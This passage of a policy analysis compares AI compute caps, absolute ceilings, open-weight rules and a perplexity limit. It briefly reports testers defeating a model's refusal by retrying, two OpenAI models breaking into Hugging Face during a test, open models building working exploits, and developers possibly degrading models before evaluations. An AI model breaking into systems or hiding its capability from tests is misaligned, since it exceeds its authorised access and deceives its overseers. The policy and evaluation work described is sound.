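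A year later, members of the same group proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that small and large models converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On smoothly growing measures without a limit, they converge only if performance rises more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

The length of task that a model can finish has no such limit. If each step fails with probability ε, the model completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q gives

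n ≈ −ln(q) / ε.

A model that fails on 1% of steps can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, and one that fails on 0.5% can complete a task of about 139 steps half the time. If the failure rate per step is proportional to how far a model's loss is above 1.7, then under the cap the leader in the example can finish tasks 1.9 times as long as the entrant can. Without the cap, the leader can finish tasks 4.7 times as long.

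An entrant could therefore sell to a programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours and only needs each piece to be right. The entrant would have more trouble selling to a programmer who wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible. Some contracts go to whichever model is best, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that the leader can keep winning those no matter how small its advantage becomes.

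Market evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models on a knowledge test. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They also assume that everyone eventually gets better methods. If leaders keep their methods secret, convergence takes longer, though Fogelson and colleagues show that it still happens on bounded measures unless shared progress stops.

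An entrant might not need to match the frontier. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a paper from an American security think tank, projected that the cost of reaching any given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, matching a model that costs $700 million today would cost $700,000 in five years. Under a cap, such a model would also be less outdated by then, because the leaders would have advanced more slowly.

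### Ways to give newcomers an allowance

Newcomers need a special allowance only if the cap limits each developer's growth from its own baseline, which a newcomer lacks, or if regulators divide a fixed total among developers.

The simplest allowance is to exempt small runs. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a later amendment added a second condition, that the run cost at least $100 million in compute. A growth cap could use either test. If regulators exempted every run below 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest capped run would go from five times the exempt size to 49 times in five years. If they instead exempted runs costing less than $100 million, the gap would grow much less, because the same money would buy more compute each year. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. If that amount grows 49% a year, it will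 reach 5 × 10²⁶ in five years, and the largest capped run will go from seven times the exempt size to about nine.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or compute in a year. They propose this test for safety duties, but it could also decide who is exempt from a growth cap. It would stop a rich company from claiming a small developer's exemption for each of its runs, if a parent company's spending counted too.

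A reserve sets aside part of a fixed total, as the European Union does in its Emissions Trading System. For 2013 to 2020, the EU's 2009 emissions directive reserved 5% of all allowances, about 780 million, for new entrants. Each allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide. Up to 300 million of these could support demonstration projects in carbon capture and renewable energy, leaving about 480 million for new plants. A new plant making a standard product received free allowances based on its installed capacity, a standard rate of use and a benchmark for efficient production. Electricity generation received none. For 2021 to 2030, the EU started the new-entrant reserve with 200 million allowances from its market stability reserve and added unallocated ones from the previous period.

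The capacity rule would let regulators calculate an AI entrant's allowance from its chips before it had trained anything. But it would favor entrants that could already afford chips, unless rental contracts counted as capacity. The EU also let existing plants draw on the reserve when they expanded substantially. An AI reserve with that rule could end up supplying the leaders, since they are adding the most chips.

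Frontier runs are also very large compared with any likely reserve. If regulators allowed 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of frontier training in a year, a 5% reserve would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the compute of one run at today's frontier. Split among five entrants, it would give each enough for a run a tenth the size of Grok 4's. The EU can supply many entrants at once because a steelworks needs only a tiny part of Europe's allowances. An AI regulator would probably have to choose one or two entrants, or save up the reserve over several years.

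With an auction, regulators don't have to choose the entrants themselves, but the leading companies can outbid almost anyone. Regulators could hold a separate auction for newcomers, though a start-up might still lose to a new laboratory with a rich parent company. Under a system of tradable permits, such as the one in *AI 2040*, regulators could give newcomers permits for free. A university may then prefer to sell its permit to a leading company, which would fund research but not add another developer. Regulators that want more developers would have to restrict resale for some years.

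### Rich backers, start-ups and universities

For a laboratory backed by a large company or government, $700 million is not the main obstacle. A cap based on each laboratory's own past training compute would hold it back far more than the price of chips, because it could not buy permission to grow except by buying a company with a record of training compute. It would gain most from a shared growth path and least from an exemption based on total spending.

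Some governments cannot buy the best chips at any price. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that American export rules created a 23.6-fold performance gap between unrestricted and restricted chips, and that recently proposed changes could reduce it to 3.54-fold. Even then, a state-backed entrant limited to restricted chips would need about 3.5 times as many chips for the same training run, plus the power and networks to operate them.

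Start-ups have more to gain from the lower costs under a cap. A company that can raise $1 billion over five years could pay for a frontier training run under the cap if hardware keeps improving 49% a year, but it could not afford one if training compute kept growing at its recent rate. It would still need money for experiments and enough early customers to pay for its next model.

The cap's upper limit would hardly affect universities. A $5 million grant buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour, less than a hundredth of a frontier run. A clear exemption from reporting would help them more than the right to train a model they could not afford.

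## Developers that publish their model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model for good, because other people keep their own copies. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can keep their data private and pay only for computing, the developer cannot later alter or withdraw the model, and researchers can do safety work that requires direct access to the weights.

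Publication also removes most of the tools that developers use against misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. A publisher can train its model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

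Because nobody can recall published weights, a regulator that later lowers the compute limit can only restrict new training runs. If the limit fell to half the compute used to train the largest published model, people could still build on that model.

### How far open models lag

Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher raises the lag to six months. The average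 gap in scores was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, AISI published a comparison of models' hacking ability alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, published in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

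The newest figure is slightly less favourable to open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. The tests differ, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened since July. But AISI had cautioned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

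All these figures may understate the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI suspects open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed laboratories do, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some private tests may have run open models through outside hosts that degraded their performance. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

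Open models trail closed ones by much more in training compute than in capability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth of its estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index six months after Grok 4 scored 147.4. The comparison with Grok 4 favors Kimi K2.5, because GPT-5 scored 150 with less compute than Grok 4, an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI also calls both closed-model estimates speculative. Still, developers that publish their weights evidently rely more on efficient methods than on very large runs, and a growth cap doesn't limit those methods.

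### When the gap would narrow

If a cap limited each developer to 58% yearly growth over its own past runs, a publisher with Kimi K2.5's training compute could use 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years, still less than the estimate for GPT-5. If all developers instead shared one limit that started at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and grew at the same rate, the publisher could immediately train a model with 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. If its runs grew 4x a year, they would reach the shared limit in 4.8 years.

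Open models could catch up in capability much sooner. As with China, this depends on the share s of their progress that comes from copying. If both kinds of model improve by v points a year before the cap, and the cap slows closed models and the copied progress to a fraction f of that pace, a gap of D points closes in

D / [v × (1 − s) × (1 − f)]

years. On Epoch AI's stricter measure, 8 points correspond to six months, so v is about 16. If the cap halves closed models' progress and open models owe 20% of theirs to closed ones, the gap closes in 15 months. If they owe 80%, it takes five years.

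This calculation assumes that the publishers' work continues at full speed, which is plausible on a shared path while they are far below the limit. Under an own-baseline cap, their work might also slow by half, in which case the gap would stay at 8 points and the lag would double to a year.

Restrictions on access to closed models also limit what publishers can learn from them. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* reports that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models. A publisher outside that group cannot distil those models or study their behaviour closely. But the restrictions may bring it more users, since people who cannot get the closed model have to choose another.

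### Whose compute counts

When one developer trains another's published model further, regulators must decide whether the modified model's training compute includes the original developer's work.

The simplest rule to apply counts only the compute each developer adds to a published model. However, it lets developers jointly train a model that would exceed any one developer's limit. Ten developers with limits of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each could use their full limits to train the same published model in turn. The final model would have used at least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4. Developers of closed models could do this only by sharing their weights with each other.

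The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of data takes more compute when a model has more parameters, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

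The guidelines are not legally binding, and they determine who has legal duties, not how much anyone may train. An equivalent rule in a growth cap would ignore modifications that use up to a third of the compute already in the model, and would count larger ones in full along with that inherited compute. The European Commission includes inherited compute when a provider starts from existing weights. Under such a rule, developers would have a strong reason to keep each modification just below one third. If nine developers in turn each added 30% to the compute in the model they received, the last model would contain more than ten times the original compute, and none of the modifications would have counted.

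Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the one-third threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later training always counts as part of the same model. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes Z.ai as saying that its latest release, GLM-5.3, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to post-training. Under a cap with the European rule, Z.ai would have to add the compute for that post-training to GLM-5.2's total. An independent company doing the same work would not have to count that compute if it came to less than a third of the original model's.

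Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would count much more compute. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the technical supplement to a 2025 essay, he defines a model's training compute as all the computation that could have affected it. As with the effective training footprint, a fine-tuned model inherits the original model's total. Aguirre also includes the compute used to prepare the data. If another AI produced some of that data, the compute used to train that AI counts too, and so on back through earlier models. The count stops where a human has significantly changed the input, and it leaves out trial models that people discarded.

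Aguirre's definition also covers distillation, although distillation is hard to prove. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. Inherited weights are easier to account for, because regulators can often estimate the compute used to train them from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, if the publisher discloses both.

### A small modifier under the three rules

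Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the day a 58% cap begins. A small company whose largest previous run used 10²⁴ FLOP wants to train the model further with another 10²⁴ FLOP. At the 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, this would take 1,000 H100s about a month and cost $1.4 million.

| Rule | Compute that counts | Own-baseline limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Shared limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
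|---|---|---|---|
| New compute only | 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed |
| European one-third threshold | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Aguirre's full count | 5.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 501 times over the limit | 0.2% over the limit |

Under the European threshold, the company could use up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, worth about $230 million, without any of it counting, provided it can find out or estimate the original training compute. If it cannot, the European Commission sets the threshold for the largest class of models at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is fifty times lower in this example. Whether a modification of 10²⁵ FLOP counts could therefore depend on what the publisher disclosed.

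With Aguirre's full count, the result depends mainly on whether the cap follows a shared path or each company's own baseline. On a shared path, the limit rises by 0.2% in less than two days, so the small company barely has to wait. A developer would have to wait two and a half months for a modification that added 10%, and seven and a half months for one that added a third. Under an own-baseline cap, the small company would have to wait 13.6 years, even for a modification that cost it only $1.4 million.

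Regulators could try to solve this by also counting inherited compute in a company's baseline. But then any company could get a frontier-sized baseline for very little money by fine-tuning the largest open model just before the baseline date. Enough companies would do this that the own-baseline cap would in effect become a shared path.

A shared path that counts the compute used to train inherited weights, with an exemption for very small modifications, seems the most workable option. It prevents developers from passing a model around to exceed the limit, and it puts little burden on those who make only small modifications. The exemption would need to apply to the total compute added since the original release, because a long series of small modifications could otherwise add up to a large one.

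### What different publishers want from the rules

Companies that sell chips or cloud services can give a model away and earn money when customers run or modify it. A cap on training runs would reduce demand for the largest training clusters but would not affect the rest of this business. These companies would probably prefer a cap that counts only the compute used to modify a model, because also counting the compute used to train the original could make customers' modifications illegal or at least harder to plan.

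A publisher that depends on fees for its own model has less to gain from a popular release, since other companies can host the same weights and charge less. Prices for open models are already low. AISI estimated that an attempt at its simulated network attack cost $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If a cap narrowed the remaining quality gap between open and closed models, closed developers would find it harder to charge high prices, but the publishers of open models would not necessarily earn what those developers lost.

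Chinese laboratories now lead in publishing open weights, according to ORF Middle East, partly because American restrictions have sent users elsewhere. Like other followers, they would prefer a shared path. They would also have good reason to oppose Aguirre's way of counting compute, which could add to their total the compute of any American model they had distilled. Export rules that depend on what open models can already do would give them another reason to publish.

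The same goes for European developers below the frontier, such as Mistral, a French company that has published many of its models. For Europe as a whole, the rule for those who modify models may matter more. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that many EU businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. Those businesses would gain from larger open models only if the law let them modify the models.

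The AI Act already exempts publishers from some documentation requirements if they offer the model under a free licence and don't monetise it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The exemption ends once regulators classify the model as posing systemic risk, which they presume above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A publisher that starts at Kimi K2.5's estimated training compute and increases it by 58% a year would pass that threshold in about 14 months.

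University researchers rarely train large models but often need the weights of one. Aguirre's proposal in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* would require developers to report every model above 10²⁵ FLOP. With the original model's compute included, a student who fine-tuned a frontier-sized model on a single chip would have to file a report. The student would be exempt under the European threshold, because the fine-tuning would use far less than a third of the original model's training compute.

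### Scrutiny, defence and actors outside the cap

Supporters of open weights argue that closed access leaves too many people undefended. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. ORF Middle East points out that no list of approved users can include every future victim. It argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for AI-assisted cyber defence in the near term for most countries and companies.

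Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders. According to The Next Web, he said that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers had also found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

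A growth cap strengthens the second argument because a published model stays close to the frontier for longer. If training compute grows 5x a year, a model published at the frontier falls to a tenth of the leader's training compute in 1.4 years. At 58% a year, this takes five years. An actor outside the cap could use the model as a starting point throughout that time. After one year, the leader's limit would be 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The actor could match that with 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of further training, almost two thirds less than training from scratch, if adding compute later works as well as using it from the start.

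The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare. According to AISI, people with access to the best closed models can use this time to fix weaknesses before others get similar capabilities without the same safeguards. A cap would lengthen the lag if it slowed open and closed models equally, and shorten it if open models kept improving and caught up.

Publishers can gain time by delaying the release of their weights. In August, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios, and by October Epoch AI listed it as an open-weight model. Regulators could require such a delay or set a lower compute limit for publication than for training. A publication limit set at a tenth of the training limit would start at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. But under a cap of 58% growth a year, the compute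 used for published models would stay five years behind that of the largest permitted run, and a publisher that wanted to train at the frontier would have to keep its best model closed.

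## Who gains and who loses under an absolute ceiling

Under an absolute ceiling, past training runs don't affect how much compute a developer may use, so there is no baseline to inflate or buy. Whether a developer gains or loses depends mostly on whether it is above or below the ceiling when the rule begins.

### Two ceilings for the four developers

A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP is below the largest existing runs of three of the four illustrative developers. The leader could train its next model with at most a fiftieth of the compute of its largest so far, the fast follower with a tenth, and the open-weight developer with a fifth. Only the small entrant, at 10²⁴ FLOP, could still grow, and only tenfold. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a run at this limit costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise.

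Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the leader can only double its largest training run, while the entrant can multiply its own by a thousand. Every developer that can afford the $1.4 billion for a run at the ceiling ends up at the same limit.

| Illustrative developer | Next run under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, relative to its largest so far | Next run under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP | Years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 4x a year |
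|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1/50 | 2x | 0.5 |
| Fast follower | 1/10 | 10x | 1.7 |
| Open-weight developer | 1/5 | 20x | 2.2 |
| Small entrant | 10x | 1,000x | 5.0 |

### Models already above the line

The lower ceiling applies to new training runs, so it may harm the leader less than it seems to. If the leader can keep selling its existing model, the ceiling protects that model from competition and the leader no longer has to pay for a successor. A growth path with a past starting date would give the same protection. The follower and the open-weight developer also keep their larger models, so the ranking on the day the ceiling begins could last for years.

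Better training methods would gradually erode this advantage. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would match the leader's old model after ln 50 / ln *a* years. Estimates of *a* for catching up include 3 and 16, which give waits of 3.6 and 1.4 years. The wait would be longer if methods improved more slowly once nobody could try them in large runs.

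The leader could use its old model to write training data for new models that stay under the ceiling. The new models would probably be better than an entrant's models of the same size, unless the entrant could distil the old model too. Counting the old model's compute towards the new one would prevent this but be hard to enforce.

Regulators could instead order companies to withdraw every model above the ceiling. That would immediately remove the leader's advantage, but it would also take away a product that many customers rely on. It would be unfair to developers of closed models, because nobody can withdraw published weights. The open-weight developer's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model might become the strongest one still in use.

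A milder rule would let companies keep selling their old models but forbid further training of them. Those models would slowly go out of date, while companies could still train new models below the ceiling to cover recent events and resist newly discovered attacks. An entrant might therefore win customers well before its model matched the leader's in general ability.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill uses 10²⁵ operations as a threshold for regulation, not a permanent ceiling. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least that much compute and lets the head of a new Department of Artificial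 Intelligence adjust the figure every year.

At first, though, the trigger would work much like a ceiling, because the bill would pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Afterward, developers could go above 10²⁵ operations with permission. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

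The small entrant could keep growing throughout the pause as long as it stayed below the ceiling. The other three developers could not train models near the size of their current ones, but they could apparently keep selling models they had already released. An unreleased model would be worth nothing until the pause ended. A company that expected the bill to pass would therefore have a reason to release its newest model early, and one that had held a model back for more safety testing would be worse off.

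The ban on fine-tuning would affect many companies besides the leading developers. If an open model had taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a small business could not adapt it, even if doing so took only a few dollars' worth of compute. Kimi K2.5 is probably below this threshold, so developers could still modify it and might prefer it to larger models for this reason.

No one knows how long the pause would last. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, so it would presumably be slow to staff a licensing department. But under this bill, slow hiring would prolong the pause.

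The permanent part of the bill is a ceiling on capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Press accounts of the introduced bill describe AI that surpasses human abilities. A ban on matching people would stop the leading developers sooner than a ban on surpassing them. The wording about easy modification matters more to publishers of open weights, who would have to worry about what anyone could turn their models into, while a closed developer can control who modifies its model.

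Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Small models can also deceive people, so unless this ban has its own compute threshold, it could apply to the entrant even while the pause did not.

The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. Unlike the developer of a closed model, a publisher of open weights could not obey such an order.

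Some of the bill's supporters work for companies that would have to stop their largest training runs under it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names among the supporters an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who said he was not speaking for his employer.

A ceiling in one country also does not limit developers elsewhere. If the illustrative follower were Chinese and its runs grew 4x a year, it would pass the paused leader's largest run in 14 months. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the new department would have to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement, but the American pause would not depend on reaching one.

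The bill was still in committee in November. Democrats have since won the midterm elections. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda on its first day in control.

### Ceilings by treaty

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, mainly proposes that countries agree on a compute threshold and ban the development of AI systems above it. They would also negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban, prepare emergency plans and protect whistleblowers. The threshold would apply to every developer in every member country, so a follower could escape it only by training in a country outside the treaty. What developers gain or lose would depend on how high the threshold is, and negotiators from countries with large AI companies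 would have good reason to ask for a high one.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is far stricter. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. None of the four illustrative developers could train with more compute than they already have. The leader's next run could use a five-hundredth of the compute of its largest run so far, and the entrant would already be at the limit.

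The MIRI draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, while preserving access to safe current AI applications. Under a compute ceiling alone, rivals could catch up with old models by finding better methods, but a research ban would prevent that if it worked. The leaders would lose the future advances they had invested in, but they might keep the best products on the market for as long as the agreement lasted, which could be a very long time. The agreement would then benefit the companies whose work it is meant to stop, though price controls or a tax on those products could take back some of the gain.

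In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and a limit on how fast anyone may run a model of 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The training ceiling lets everyone converge, as in the example above, and the speed limit also restricts what a leader could do with its spare chips.

His rule that models inherit the compute of those they came from affects developers surprisingly equally under a ceiling. If somebody publishes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every developer that starts from it can add at most another 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By starting from that model, an entrant could reach the legal maximum for about $700 million instead of $1.4 billion.

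### A fixed line becomes cheaper to reach

With a fixed ceiling, the cost of the largest permitted run falls each year, whereas with a 58% growth cap it stays roughly constant. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, a 10²⁷ FLOP run that costs $1.4 billion today will cost $190 million in five years. Many more companies could then afford to train at the limit.

Regulators would have to watch all of them. The table shows how many training runs at the limit could happen at the same time if every AI chip in the world were used for them. The figures are based on 120-day runs and a starting stock of 16 million H100-equivalents that grows 2.5x a year. In practice most chips would be serving customers, so the trend is more informative than the totals.

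| Limit | Cost of a run at the limit today | Cost after five years | Possible simultaneous runs today | Possible simultaneous runs after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth path (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, rising 58% a year) | $700 million | $940 million | 130 | 1,300 |
| Ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | $190 million | 66 | 6,500 |
| Ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | $1.9 million | 6,600 | 650,000 |

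Possible runs rise tenfold under the growth cap and almost a hundredfold under either ceiling, and the compute overhang grows with them.

Algorithmic progress widens access further, because it raises the capability of every run at the limit. Suppose methods improve 3x a year and rivals copy each improvement after six months. A leader with five times their compute has an effective advantage of about 8.7x, which is 5x from chips multiplied by 1.7x from newer methods. Once everyone trains at the ceiling, the leader's advantage falls to 1.7x.

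Capability would keep rising under a fixed compute ceiling because training methods improve. If training efficiency tripled every year for five years, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would match a 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run using today's methods, which is almost five times the size of the leader's existing run. To prevent this, regulators would have to lower the ceiling to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s could complete a run of that size in four months, and with better chips it would cost about $8,000, so regulators would be trying to police hobbyists.

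MIRI's proposal would monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP. A run of that size costs about $14,000 today and takes five weeks on eight H100s, so many university laboratories would have to accept monitoring. The proposal's ban on research is meant to stop methods improving to the point where such small runs become dangerous. The ban would most hurt developers with few chips but clever researchers, who could otherwise keep making progress under the ceiling.

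### A ceiling on perplexity

Regulators could avoid repeatedly lowering a compute limit by setting a ceiling on what models can do. In a 22 November essay, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

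Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p(xᵢ) is the probability it gave to the token that actually came, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so a limit on capability is a minimum perplexity.

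*OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ*, a Russian-language article on the Belarusian technology site kv.by, summarises the figures Pachocki's essay gave for OpenAI's own models. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, models unexpectedly gained new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and Pachocki expects further large changes at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4, and would be about 50% in the range that worries him.

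Suppose developers agree to limit perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to a level that a large company can reach with 10²⁷ FLOP. A company whose methods are five times as efficient needs only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a compute ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the efficient company could continue training and produce a far better model. Under the perplexity limit, both companies have to stop at the same quality of prediction, so neither the large company's size nor the efficient company's methods can produce a better base model (the model that comes out of pretraining).

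This is true only of base models, though. The efficient company has saved about $1.1 billion, and the large company has more chips for everything that comes after pretraining. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's own warning that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. If the other measurements didn't cover reasoning, companies at the limit would compete on reinforcement learning and on how long their models could think, and the company with the most chips would probably win.

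Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the minimum perplexity a model could reach, because some of any text is unpredictable. This makes it hard to tell how much a new limit would permit. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues used for a different measure of loss, the part of the loss above the minimum is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.155. If a similar formula applied here, going from a limit of 0.8 to one of 0.7 would take about 14 times as much effective compute if the minimum were 0.5, but 87 times as much if it were 0.6. Negotiators could therefore permit a very large increase in effective compute while believing it was small.

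Developers would also have a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. A company could exclude the kinds of text used in the official test from its training data, or degrade a model slightly before the test and restore it afterwards. Laboratories already use different test data, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from a dataset it has tracked for years, so a standard built on that dataset would favor OpenAI over its rivals, at least at first.

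The limit would move when developers reached a safety milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) gives the example of a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It adds that the proposal leaves open who would check that developers had reached the milestone.

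Who gains could depend on whether the limit rises for everyone at once or for each company separately. If it rises for everyone once anyone has built a good enough monitor, the leader has a strong reason to pay for the research, since it can't otherwise use its extra chips and money on a better base model. Followers would be happy to let it pay, and some might prefer the milestone to be met late, after they had caught up. If each company has to meet the milestone by itself, the one with the best safety team can exceed the old limit first and may gain a new lead. Publishers of open weights might never qualify, because they cannot make users run the monitor.

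Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a more basic doubt about regulating models case by case. According to Common Dreams (2026), they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies could use official approval to justify continuing. They were responding to Amodei, whose latest proposals would also require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. A perplexity limit depends less on an assessor's judgement, but if new abilities appear suddenly at levels nobody predicted, as Pachocki says they did below 0.8, nobody can know in advance which level is safe.

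### How a common limit changes the contest

Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that a limit on spending can help the weaker of two rivals and raise the total they spend. In their model, two lobbyists compete for one political prize. The one who spends more wins, and both lose what they spend. The prize is worth v₁ to the stronger lobbyist and a smaller amount, v₂, to the weaker.

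Without a limit, neither can settle on a fixed sum, because the rival would spend slightly more and win. They therefore vary their spending unpredictably, and the weaker one often spends nothing. Their expected total is

(v₂/2) × (1 + v₂/v₁).

If the limit m is below v₂/2, both competitors spend exactly m, because an even chance of winning is worth more than m to each of them and neither can outbid the other. Their total spending is then 2m. If m is between v₂/2 and v₂, the limit changes how they vary their spending but not the expected total.

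Suppose having the best AI model is worth $10 billion to a leader and $6 billion to a follower. Without a limit, together they spend $4.8 billion on average. The follower stays out 40% of the time and wins 30% of the time. With a limit of $2.9 billion each, both spend the full amount, so the total rises to $5.8 billion and the follower wins half the time. A limit of $1.4 billion, the cost of 10²⁷ FLOP, still gives the follower an even chance but cuts the total to $2.8 billion. In this example, total spending rises only if the limit is between $2.4 billion and $3 billion, a ceiling of roughly 1.7 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

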